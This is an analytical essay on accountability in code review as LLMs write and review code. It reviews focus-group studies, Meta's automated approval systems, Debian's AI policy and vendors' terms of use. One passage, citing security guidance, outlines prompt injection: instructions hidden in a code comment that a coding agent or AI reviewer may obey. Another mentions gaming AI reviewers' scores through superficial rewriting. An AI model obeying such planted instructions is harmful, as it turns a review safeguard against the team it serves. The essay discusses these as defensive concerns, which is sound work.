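The best evidence for self-regulation is a change in what participants said about pride. Before the sessions, most had named it as a key reason they felt accountable for quality, but they played it down in the group. When the moderator asked about this, they explained that they wanted to help the group agree.

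The evidence for a move from individual to collective accountability is weaker. The researchers point out that interviewees spoke of "my work", while people in the focus groups said "we" and "each other". But these were different people, and people are more likely to say "we" when they discuss code in a group. One interviewee had also said that senior colleagues who passed faulty code would be accountable for it too. Developers therefore seem to know shared accountability from their jobs, and the focus groups may only have given them an occasion to express it.

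### When ChatGPT is the reviewer

For the second hour, 18 of the 23 participants had submitted their own Python code from their jobs or open-source projects. The other five had only code they couldn't make public, but they joined the discussion. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 4 to act as an expert Python developer and give thorough feedback on each submission. Participants then read and discussed these reviews.

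According to Alami and colleagues, the LLM disrupted the move to collective accountability for four reasons. The most basic is the lack of reciprocity. In a peer review, the author answers to the reviewer for the code, and the reviewer answers to the team for approving it, but ChatGPT can't answer for anything. One participant said that if an LLM reviewed her code, "I'll be the only person responsible".

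Participants also missed human interaction, which one said would make him feel more accountable. A third reason was the lack of social validation. "There is no reputation in the game," said one participant, who saw no personal pride in it either. Another said he or she wouldn't feel the same joy at praise from a machine. Pride therefore seems to depend partly on another person noticing good work. An author may lose more than one of the four drivers when an LLM replaces the human reviewer.

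The last reason was that participants didn't trust ChatGPT. It was not given the rest of the code, so some of its comments didn't apply. All the participants used LLMs daily, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the distrust. One participant said he might not act on ChatGPT's suggestions unless they concerned a very big issue.

Yet participants overwhelmingly thought the reviews were good. One was impressed by how ChatGPT had connected information from different parts of the code, and another appreciated security comments that he might not have thought of himself. A third suggested using an LLM for a first review before colleagues see the pull request, as the researchers also recommend. Developers can thus find an LLM's criticism useful without feeling accountable to it.

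### How much follows from the focus groups?

The study supports the conclusion that some developers in early 2024 expected to feel differently about an LLM's review than about a colleague's. It can't show that they would write or check code less carefully, because nobody revised any code during the second hour, and the researchers didn't count defects or measure how long people spent checking. The researchers say they have evidence of accountability, but not that it leads to better code.

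One participant expected "less accountability" overall, while another expected to be the only person responsible. An author who feels less accountable will probably check the code less, but one who can no longer rely on a colleague may check it more. Collective accountability can also make people careless if each assumes that the others have checked the code.

The teams were simulated. Participants shared no codebase and would not work together afterwards, so their reputations were at little risk. Losing a human reviewer might matter more in a real team than it did here. However, participants may have been describing how a good team should work rather than how their own does.

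Every group discussed peer review first and ChatGPT second. Talking for an hour about holding one another accountable could easily have made ChatGPT look worse by comparison. The researchers could have tested this by reversing the order for two of the groups. They also used Alami's code examples in the first hour and participants' own code in the second. This change can't easily explain the result, because people presumably care more about their own code and should have felt more accountable in the second hour.

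Some of the questions were suggestive too. The moderator asked whether LLM reviews could accurately reflect participants' reputation among their peers, and an earlier questionnaire had asked about pride, integrity and reputation. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire could have influenced the discussion, although it avoided the word "accountability". Six participants later supported the findings in a feedback session. This makes it less likely that the researchers misunderstood them, but doesn't show how they would act at work.

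Finally, ChatGPT was the only reviewer of the code in the second hour. Many teams now add an AI reviewer and keep a human one. The study didn't test this arrangement, even though participants suggested it.

### A second study by the same lead researcher

A later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), removed one of these weaknesses by having both people and an LLM review the same code. Twenty engineers each submitted code they had written. Usually two or three other participants reviewed it in writing, and so did ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Alami interviewed the engineers about both kinds of review in September 2024. In August 2025, 15 of them returned to discuss new ChatGPT reviews, which the researchers had tailored to each person's preferences for format, tone and purpose.

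The main topic was how developers deal with criticism. Thirteen of the 20 developers said they talked to the reviewer to clear things up, and 11 said they told themselves that the comment was about the code and not about them. For 14, accountability was one reason for responding constructively. One called quality "a collective thing" for which everyone on a team should be responsible.

With ChatGPT, participants spoke only of their own responsibility. One said he would have "no one to blame but myself" if something went wrong, whereas in a team everybody is accountable. Another always verifies ChatGPT's suggestions before acting on them. The study reports the same shift from collective to individual accountability, but its examples suggest that code authors can respond by checking more carefully.

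This confirmation isn't independent, because Alami led both studies, conducted the interviews and did the first round of analysis each time, and Ernst co-authored both. The researchers recruited the participants separately, so the interviews are new evidence, but someone who has already found a shift from collective to individual accountability is more likely to recognise it in new interviews. Alami and Ernst had also published part of the 2024 interviews in an earlier paper, so that paper and this one aren't separate sources either.

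The second study has some of the same weaknesses as the first. The interviews always covered the human reviews before ChatGPT's. Participants were anonymous to one another, so a careless review couldn't damage anyone's standing. Most said anonymity hadn't affected their reviews, but people are poor judges of such influences.

The interviews also show that accountability among colleagues has drawbacks, which get little attention in the first study. Two participants avoid reviewers they find harsh or picky. "We go for the ones that are not as picky," one said. A developer who can choose a lenient reviewer is not very accountable, and an AI reviewer that comments on every change is harder to avoid. Other participants soften their comments to avoid conflict. Several found ChatGPT's reviews easier to take because its tone was neutral and they didn't have to worry about upsetting anyone.

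But disagreements between colleagues can also lead to new standards. One participant said his team discusses a disputed comment, votes if it can't agree and sometimes turns the result into a guideline, since the whole team has to maintain the code. An author who deals with an LLM's comments alone can decide faster, but nobody else hears about the decision. At the online shop, one author might follow an AI reviewer's advice to archive addresses, while another rejects the same advice and deletes them. Alami and colleagues warn that teams could drift from their shared standards this way, though they didn't observe it.

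### Which causes could better models remove?

Of the four causes, distrust should be the easiest for better models to remove. In 2024, participants complained that ChatGPT couldn't see the rest of the code, but current review tools can search a whole codebase. The second study suggests that the other causes would remain. One engineer said in 2025 that LLMs understand very complicated code that people often don't, but she still found human feedback slightly more important because "I need my co-workers to understand my code too".

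A model can be friendly, answer questions and remember earlier conversations, but human interaction depends only partly on such abilities. Another engineer found a person's review heartwarming because the reviewer had spent time reading and understanding her code, whereas ChatGPT had needed about a second. A third felt he owed his reviewers an open mind because they had put effort into helping him, and a better model won't create this sense of obligation by working faster.

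An LLM's review might provide some social validation if colleagues can read it. A developer who regularly gets bad AI reviews in front of the team may well worry about what colleagues think, although the audience is then still the colleagues rather than the LLM. People can also feel judged by the machine itself. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) cites an experiment on mental health screening by Raimi and colleagues, which found that people can see a conversational agent as more judgmental than a human professional, even when both provide the same information. This weakens the claim that nobody can feel accountable to an LLM, though a patient's fear of judgment is different from a developer's sense of duty to a team.

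An LLM can take over some of an audience's tasks. It can ask the author to explain a change and block the merge until the answer is good enough, as one practitioner's quiz agent does. That would give the author a reason to prepare an account. But Xu and colleagues also cite work by Baumann and colleagues on academic peer review, where superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate an AI reviewer's scores. If the same is true of code review, authors could pass the LLM's check by polishing their explanations without understanding the change any better.

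Making a model more capable would not by itself create reciprocity. A colleague who approves the function for deleting addresses may have to explain herself when an invoice comes out blank, and others may trust her reviews less afterwards. A model has no standing in the team to lose. The company that sells it could accept contractual responsibility for missed defects, but the author still wouldn't have a colleague who shares the blame.

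### What other researchers have found

The largest related study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), examines what developers write online. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered out irrelevant ones and randomly sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the claims in each text and attached a quotation to every label. It labelled them from neutral, critical and appreciative points of view so that neither optimists nor pessimists would dominate. From the resulting 4,838 labels, the researchers manually developed a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

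According to the theory, thorough review strengthens a team's collective ownership of its code, while automated review undermines it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that with automation, people read less closely and have fewer of the exchanges through which a team comes to own a change. One practitioner said, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it."

This resembles the loss of collective accountability in the focus groups, and it comes from a different team and different sources. But the quotation is about the lack of a human review, so it doesn't imply that adding an AI review does harm if a colleague still reads the change. In the theory, an AI assistant can also make a reviewer more effective by handling routine problems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

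The researchers describe their theory as proposed, not validated. Online articles overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the articles may have been written by LLMs. The writers also read one another, so a claim that appears in many articles may come from only a few sources. The study therefore shows that the worry about lost ownership exists well beyond the participants in Alami's studies, but it does not show that AI review causes the loss.

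In a separate analysis in the same paper, the share of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written changes. This gives some reason for optimism, because the share should have risen if AI were steadily eroding people's sense of responsibility. However, the analysis is about AI writing code, not reviewing it, and some of the recorded reviews may have been careless.

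The comparison with human-written changes also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Often the only person who examines an agent's change is the developer who gave the agent the task. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For accountability, it makes more sense not to count the developer, because reading the change is just part of their job as its author and makes nobody else answerable for it.

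Some developers insist that this individual responsibility is enough to keep standards high. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* quotes several prominent programmers, including Armin Ronacher, who treats every line as his own responsibility, whoever wrote it, and Simon Willison, who calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. Both write for a large public, so they have a reputation to protect even if no colleague reviews their code. A little-known developer whose changes only an LLM reviews has a smaller audience and less of a reputation to protect.

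### When the LLM is an additional reviewer

GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025, but people still made the final decision on each change. Xu and colleagues used its introduction as a natural experiment to study open-source projects. At first, contributors submitted many more pull requests, and maintainers had more to review. Over time, people contributed less, while bots kept contributing more. Most of these were simple bots that open routine pull requests by fixed rules. Reviews of human-written changes became faster, but bots' changes took longer to review and merge.

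The study doesn't measure accountability, but a maintainer with more to review has less attention for each change. Xu and colleagues had predicted the decline in human contributions partly because AI feedback might reduce people's motivation. That would fit the loss of pride and recognition Alami's participants described, but counts of pull requests can't show why people contributed less. The researchers also cite a study by Wessel and colleagues, which found that projects merged more pull requests after adopting older, rule-based review bots, but maintainers and contributors communicated less. A tool can therefore displace some human interaction even if the project doesn't formally remove the human reviewer.

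An LLM added as an extra reviewer can also gradually become the only reviewer. This happened with many changes at the company that told its engineers to double their output. For those changes, the company had in effect adopted the arrangement from the focus groups' second hour.

When a person and an LLM both review a change, it can be hard to decide who is to blame for a mistake. Kamalı and colleagues describe a case in which a review agent writes a confident but misleading security report, and a developer relies on it too much and approves the change. They cite the "problem of many hands", where so many parties contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly responsible for it. At the online shop, the author, the colleague who approved the change, the person who set up the AI reviewer and its vendor could all blame one another. Respondents in the survey by Dorner and colleagues also expected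 to have to "review the AI review", which adds another judgment that somebody has to answer for.

Kamalı and colleagues propose that a person make the final decision and that a permanent record show who authorised what. This settles formal accountability, because every authorisation is tied to a named person. It does less for felt accountability, because a person can authorise a change out of habit, without giving it further thought.

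A rule against blaming the tool might do more. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who argues that review improves if a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because code authors then know that they are responsible for the result. In the public-good example, such a rule keeps the 6-point loss of reputation even when an AI reviewer missed the same mistake. Nobody has tested whether such a rule works, and it could also encourage people to hide their mistakes.

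Authors can also give their colleagues a reason to take a review seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* concludes that reviewers need to see human judgment behind an AI-generated change before they give it their attention. They look for signs that the author has understood and tested the change, kept it to a sensible size and will respond to comments. If the author at the online shop writes "I checked what else uses saved addresses", colleagues can hold him to it. Having to write that sentence may also remind him to check the invoices if he hasn't yet.

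## Should a person approve every change, and how?

The sides in this debate disagree less than their slogans suggest. Monperrus, who announced the end of code review, would still have people approve high-risk changes. Newman and colleagues cite Debian as requiring human review of every pull request, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) calls only for contributors to review their own AI-assisted work. The dispute is about which changes need a second person, and what that person must do for the approval to be meaningful.

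### The case for requiring human review

According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers let coding agents run commands, install packages and push code without approval. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a code comment. Defra, the British government's environment department, warns that nobody can fully fix this weakness. Its guidance therefore calls for human approval before any action that merges code, and for a second reviewer on security-critical parts.

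This argument would hold even if agents wrote perfect code, because an AI reviewer that reads the hidden instruction may obey it too. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this problem and that human reviewers aren't vulnerable to it. But a person's approval helps only if they read enough of the change to notice the trick.

Debian relies more on the submitter's responsibility than on review by a second person. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals about LLMs, including an outright ban. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted output, and rejects "blindly accepting or uploading" it. Whoever submits a contribution remains accountable for it. The text doesn't require anyone else's approval, and it encourages but doesn't require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

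Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, of which 144 ranked the ban above "none of the above" and 257 ranked it below. A milder proposal, which asked contributors to disclose substantial use of AI and be ready to justify their changes, lost to the winning text by 148 votes to 203.

The ban's supporters also argued that newcomers who submit LLM output strain the people who check it. They said these newcomers don't learn how Debian's packages work, so they can't later replace a developer who burns out. The winning text addresses this only by requiring contributors to understand what they submit, which is hard to verify from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, people who check packages still have only the diff to judge from.

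### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus argues that when agents write the code, human review provides a false sense of security. An LLM can write hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that a person reading a diff is unlikely to see. Checking properly takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves code that looks right and passes the tests. Agents also produce more code than people can read. The team loses time waiting for reviews that aren't a real check.

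Even before agents, code review took 10% to 15% of working hours at large organisations, and waits often exceeded a day, according to figures Monperrus cites. As AI reviewers catch more defects, fewer are left for a person to find, but the person's review takes as long as before. Monperrus believes that for most bug fixes, small features and routine updates, the time spent on mandatory review already outweighs the benefit. Agents would approve these changes, providing test results, security scans and a record of their reasoning, and would call in a person when they were unsure or the risk was high. People would still decide on new architecture and on regulated code that needs a named person to answer for it.

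Monperrus answers several objections by moving human judgment to other stages of the work. Design documents should protect a program's architecture, and questions about privacy or fairness should be handled in planning and in monitoring after release. This fits the evidence that reading code is a poor way to discover that a team is solving the wrong problem. To reduce missed defects, Monperrus would require several independent agents to agree before a change goes in.

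The essay presents no new data, and some of its evidence is weak. It relies on the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but METR found that a fix that passes those tests may still be unacceptable to the project. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Song's experiment showed that two reviews by the same model can differ. Several agents will catch more problems than one agent will, but they can all miss a rule that none of them has read. The longer reviews in Chen and Stratton's data also suggest that human reviewers don't always end up approving changes without scrutiny.

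Some companies have already gone further than Monperrus. Newman and colleagues point to StrongDM's agent-driven factory, which bans human code review, and to OpenAI, whose "Harness Engineering" describes its own agent-run development. One advantage of a strict ban over an optional exemption is that nobody can count on a colleague to catch a mistake later, so the team has to build checks that are good enough without human review. The factories show that a company can develop software this way, but not how often that software fails. Newman and colleagues also mention online criticism of the quality of publicly available factory code.

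### Sorting changes by risk

At Meta, the owner of Facebook, a system called RADAR approves low-risk code changes and sends the rest to people for review (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). Within a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% and the amount of code per change had roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

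Most changes have to pass four kinds of check:

1. Eligibility: RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and anything that needs an additional review.
2. Risk score: a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a serious failure in software that people are using. Only changes below a certain rank qualify, such as the safest 20%.
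3. AI review: an LLM reads the code and looks for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests. It needs a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of a bug or security problem disqualifies the change.
4. Automatic validation: the usual builds and tests must give acceptable results.

The limits depend on who or what made the change:

| Source of the change | Risk limit | Further conditions |
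|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule that software applies throughout the code | None | People vet the rule once, and no AI reviews each change |
| An AI agent following a standard set of instructions | Safest 50% for trusted instructions, otherwise safest 20% | No incidents in 60 days, few reversals, a daily limit |
| A person | Safest 5% by default | An eligible role, and a link to a team that is on call when the software fails |

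After RADAR approves an agent's change, a delay gives a person time to reject it. Human authors can accept RADAR's approval or still wait for a colleague's review. At the online shop, a system like this would probably pass a change that tidies up the code for the address page. It should send the function that deletes addresses to a person, because that function changes what happens to customers' data.

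RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. These changes were reversed a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, or in about 70% less time.

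Much of RADAR's advantage in incident rate may come from sorting, because it picks the changes that are least likely to cause trouble. In an example of risk scoring from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, and the other 90% include the remaining 40%. Per change, the risky group causes (60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5 times as many incidents, even if both groups get the same review.

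A fair test would send a random half of the changes that RADAR has cleared to human reviewers. The closest evidence is a footnote about the incidents. Domain experts examined each one and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This supports Meta's policy, but the footnote's wording is ambiguous and the judgment comes from inside the company.

Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they give reversal and incident rates only for all of RADAR's changes together, so readers can't compare the rates before and after. They consider the loss of knowledge-sharing acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people typically review, but they expect this could change as automation spreads.

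### What one more review is worth

A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies. The expected saving from having a person review a change is

saving = p × m × h × L

where p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, m is the share of such defects that tests and AI reviewers miss, h is the share of those that the person catches, and L is the loss if one gets through. Suppose that p is 2%, m is 50% and h is 30%. Then three reviews in a thousand prevent a serious defect. If a review takes €30 of working time, it pays for itself only if such a defect costs more than €10,000 on average. For a low-risk change with a p of 0.1%, the defect would have to cost more than €200,000.

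The numbers are invented, but each position is in effect a claim about one or two of these quantities. Monperrus argues that m is shrinking and that h is low for AI-written code. Defra's concern with security-critical code makes sense because L can be very large there. Meta selects changes with a small p.

The size of m depends mainly on whether tests can capture what a team wants. Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers" who state requirements precisely enough for agents to act on them. That works when somebody remembers to state the requirement. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but somebody first has to notice that such a requirement exists. If nothing an agent has been given mentions that old invoices need their addresses, it has no reason to ask for human review. RADAR largely avoids this difficulty by favouring changes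 that aren't supposed to alter what the program does.

Estimates of h are no better. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone found half of the planted problems, while every bug in CR-Bench had got past the people who reviewed the change. A reviewer who catches a third of what the machines miss is worth the time on a payment system but not on a help page. The value of h can also change. If routine changes no longer compete for reviewers' attention, as Adams and colleagues hope, people could review the rest more carefully, but they don't report whether reviewers at Meta did.

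The formula also omits what the reviewer learns from reading the change. It treats p as fixed, although an author who expects a colleague's questions may take more care.

### Who answers for harm?

An AI company is unlikely to pay for damage caused by its agent's code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analysed 14 documents that set the terms of use for nine AI coding tools, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Two researchers independently read the documents and compared how they divide rights and responsibilities. The terms consistently let users keep or use the tools' output and leave users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

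OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate the output, "including using human review as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms place the risk of use on the customer and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains go further and require users to cover certain claims against those companies. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about its output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features.

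Treude used the contract terms available in February 2026, and large customers may have negotiated better ones. The terms also don't settle how a court would rule if a third party sued. Treude points out that they treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act. This makes sense when a developer accepts suggestions one at a time, but less so when an agent plans and makes many changes in a row with little supervision.

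Under the terms, responsibility doesn't shift to the AI company, whether or not the online shop keeps human review. The shop still has to put things right with its customers. Human approval mostly affects which employee the shop can hold responsible.

That employee may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame although the information in the control room was misleading.

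Nominal approval can put a reviewer in the same position. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve every change, and one reviewer gets 40 a day, mostly from agents. Her manager complains when they pile up. She can refuse changes but lacks the time and knowledge to tell which ones she should refuse. When someone discovers the blank invoices, the record shows that she approved the function. The shop can call it human error and send her for training without reducing the number of changes she has to review.

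Holding a reviewer responsible for a change is fairer if she has time to read it, knows enough to judge it and can refuse it without being penalized for the delay. Someone who had an hour but approved it after two seconds had control and chose not to use it. Debian's rule is reasonable by this standard because its contributors are volunteers who decide what to submit and when. The same rule would be much harsher on an employee whose company has told her to double her output. Monperrus wants a named person to sign off on regulated code, but she too could end up in a moral crumple zone if agents do all the checking and she only signs.

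Developers expect people to stay involved in code review. In a survey of 100 developers by Dorner and colleagues, 47% thought they would spend more time on it in five years, 30% about the same and 23% less. Several gave legal or organisational responsibility as a reason for keeping human review. Houck reports that developers want AI to flag risky changes but not to merge code or take final accountability. Yet earlier research that Houck cites found that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review.

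### What reviewers find helpful

If people are to approve changes, they need conditions that let them judge those changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, about 640 developers said which of 14 remedies they had used or seen and which two had helped most. The table shows nine of the 14 remedies. Its last column is a rough classification that was not part of the survey.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Mainly improves |
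|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | Attention, accountability |
| Explain the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | Knowledge |
| Write down unwritten rules | 40% | 19% | Knowledge |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | Accountability |
| Changes must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | Attention |
| Block changes that are too large | 18% | 11% | Attention |
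| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% | Attention |
| Say how AI was used and what the author understands | 18% | 10% | Knowledge, accountability |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | Knowledge |

AI review before a colleague sees the change also came first in a separate question about AI tools. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether any remedy works.

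Common remedies have an advantage in this ranking because people vote for what they know. Among people who had used or seen each remedy, 66% put self-review in their top two (27 of 41), 72% explaining intent, and 83% training. These shares are rough, because anyone who knows only one or two remedies will probably choose those. But they suggest that training ranks low mainly because few teams offer it.

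Self-review saves the reviewer from errors the author could easily have caught. It also means at least one person has read the code. One interviewee said, "you must carefully review your own code before you're asking my time". An author can still hand this step to an AI reviewer and ignore the result. One manager repeats the AI review after submission to check whether the author ran it. Self-review also can't reveal a rule that neither the author nor the AI reviewer knows.

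Writing down such rules helps both people and agents, but one developer complained that agents followed recorded decisions more strictly than anyone had intended.

Interviewees disagreed about provenance labels, which show how much of a change AI wrote. One interviewee checks every condition in human-written code for wrong logic. When AI wrote the whole change, another also asks whether it should exist at all. But others said it is hard to tell how much of a change AI wrote, or that they don't find the labels useful. The labels also don't show whether the author understands the code.

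Size limits enforce the old advice to keep changes small. Houck cites a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft in which the size of changes was already among the three biggest challenges in review. Only 26% of developers said they always wrote a detailed description of their change. Teams have long known what makes review easier but often haven't done it, so a tool that blocks oversized changes may achieve more than another guideline.

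Among the remedies, more paid time for review has the most relevant data from real firms, but it has not been properly tested. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data put more labour into review after adopting coding agents and saw no significant change in bug reports. To find out whether the extra review time explains this, researchers would need to compare them with similar firms that adopted agents without increasing review time.

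### Two new designs for review tools

Two designs from 2026 are meant to direct the reviewer's attention to the parts of a change that need it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed in workshops with 17 practitioners, seven of whom returned to sketch solutions. The participants' main worry was trust. An agent presents reliable and doubtful code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to look closely.

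In the resulting design, the reviewer starts with an overview that explains the change with diagrams and a guided tour. She then goes through the files, where the tool rates the risk of each file and line, and an AI "judge" uses traffic-light markers to flag possible problems. Finally, she reads the code in chunks, the smallest groups of edits that work on their own, each linked to the part of the request it came from. The risk ratings assume that code that people rarely change is more dangerous to touch. This is plausible for old code, but it can't be applied to a new file, which has no change history.

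Nobody has yet reviewed real code with this design. Heander and colleagues showed an animated demonstration to 43 practitioners, of whom 63% expected reviews to take less effort and 52% expected to need less effort to decide what to trust. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may already have favoured the design. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that LLMs had apparently written.

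The other design is already in use at Meta, so there is some data on how it performs. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, built a system called ARCTIC with three parts:

- Intent: an LLM infers why the developer wanted the change, mainly from the developer's conversation with the coding agent.
- Drift: an LLM that hasn't seen the conversation describes what the code does, and another compares this with the intent. The result is a score from 0 (perfect match) to 100.
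- Spotlight: an LLM picks out the few places in the code that most need a person's attention.

If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can declare the change correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague.

The inferred intent was usually right, and 101 of 112 ratings from engineers were positive. The inferred intent could give reviewers some of the missing reasons for a change without extra work for the author. The drift score also seems to influence authors. Those who saw it reduced drift between two versions of a change by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. But authors chose whether to use the new screen, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to use it. The result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.026), which assumes that seeing the score could not increase drift, but a two-sided test would have put the p-value just above the usual limit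 of 0.05.

Spotlight is the weakest part. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. It raised no concern about roughly 42% of them. One of its top five findings pointed to the right place in only 9.8% of the changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's older AI reviewer. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't justify skipping a colleague's review. Highlighting the wrong places could also do harm, since reviewers tend to look where an AI review points.

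Since the launch, Meta has attributed no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves with ARCTIC, but developers reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system. They don't report how many self-reviewed changes there were, so the difference could come from a few cases. Still, ARCTIC is supposed to let through only changes that look safe, so developers should have reversed a smaller share of them than of standard changes, as they did with RADAR.

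A drift score measures only how closely the code matches what the developer asked for. At the online shop, the developer asked for a way to delete an address, and the agent wrote one. ARCTIC would find no drift, even though deleting an address would also remove it from old invoices.
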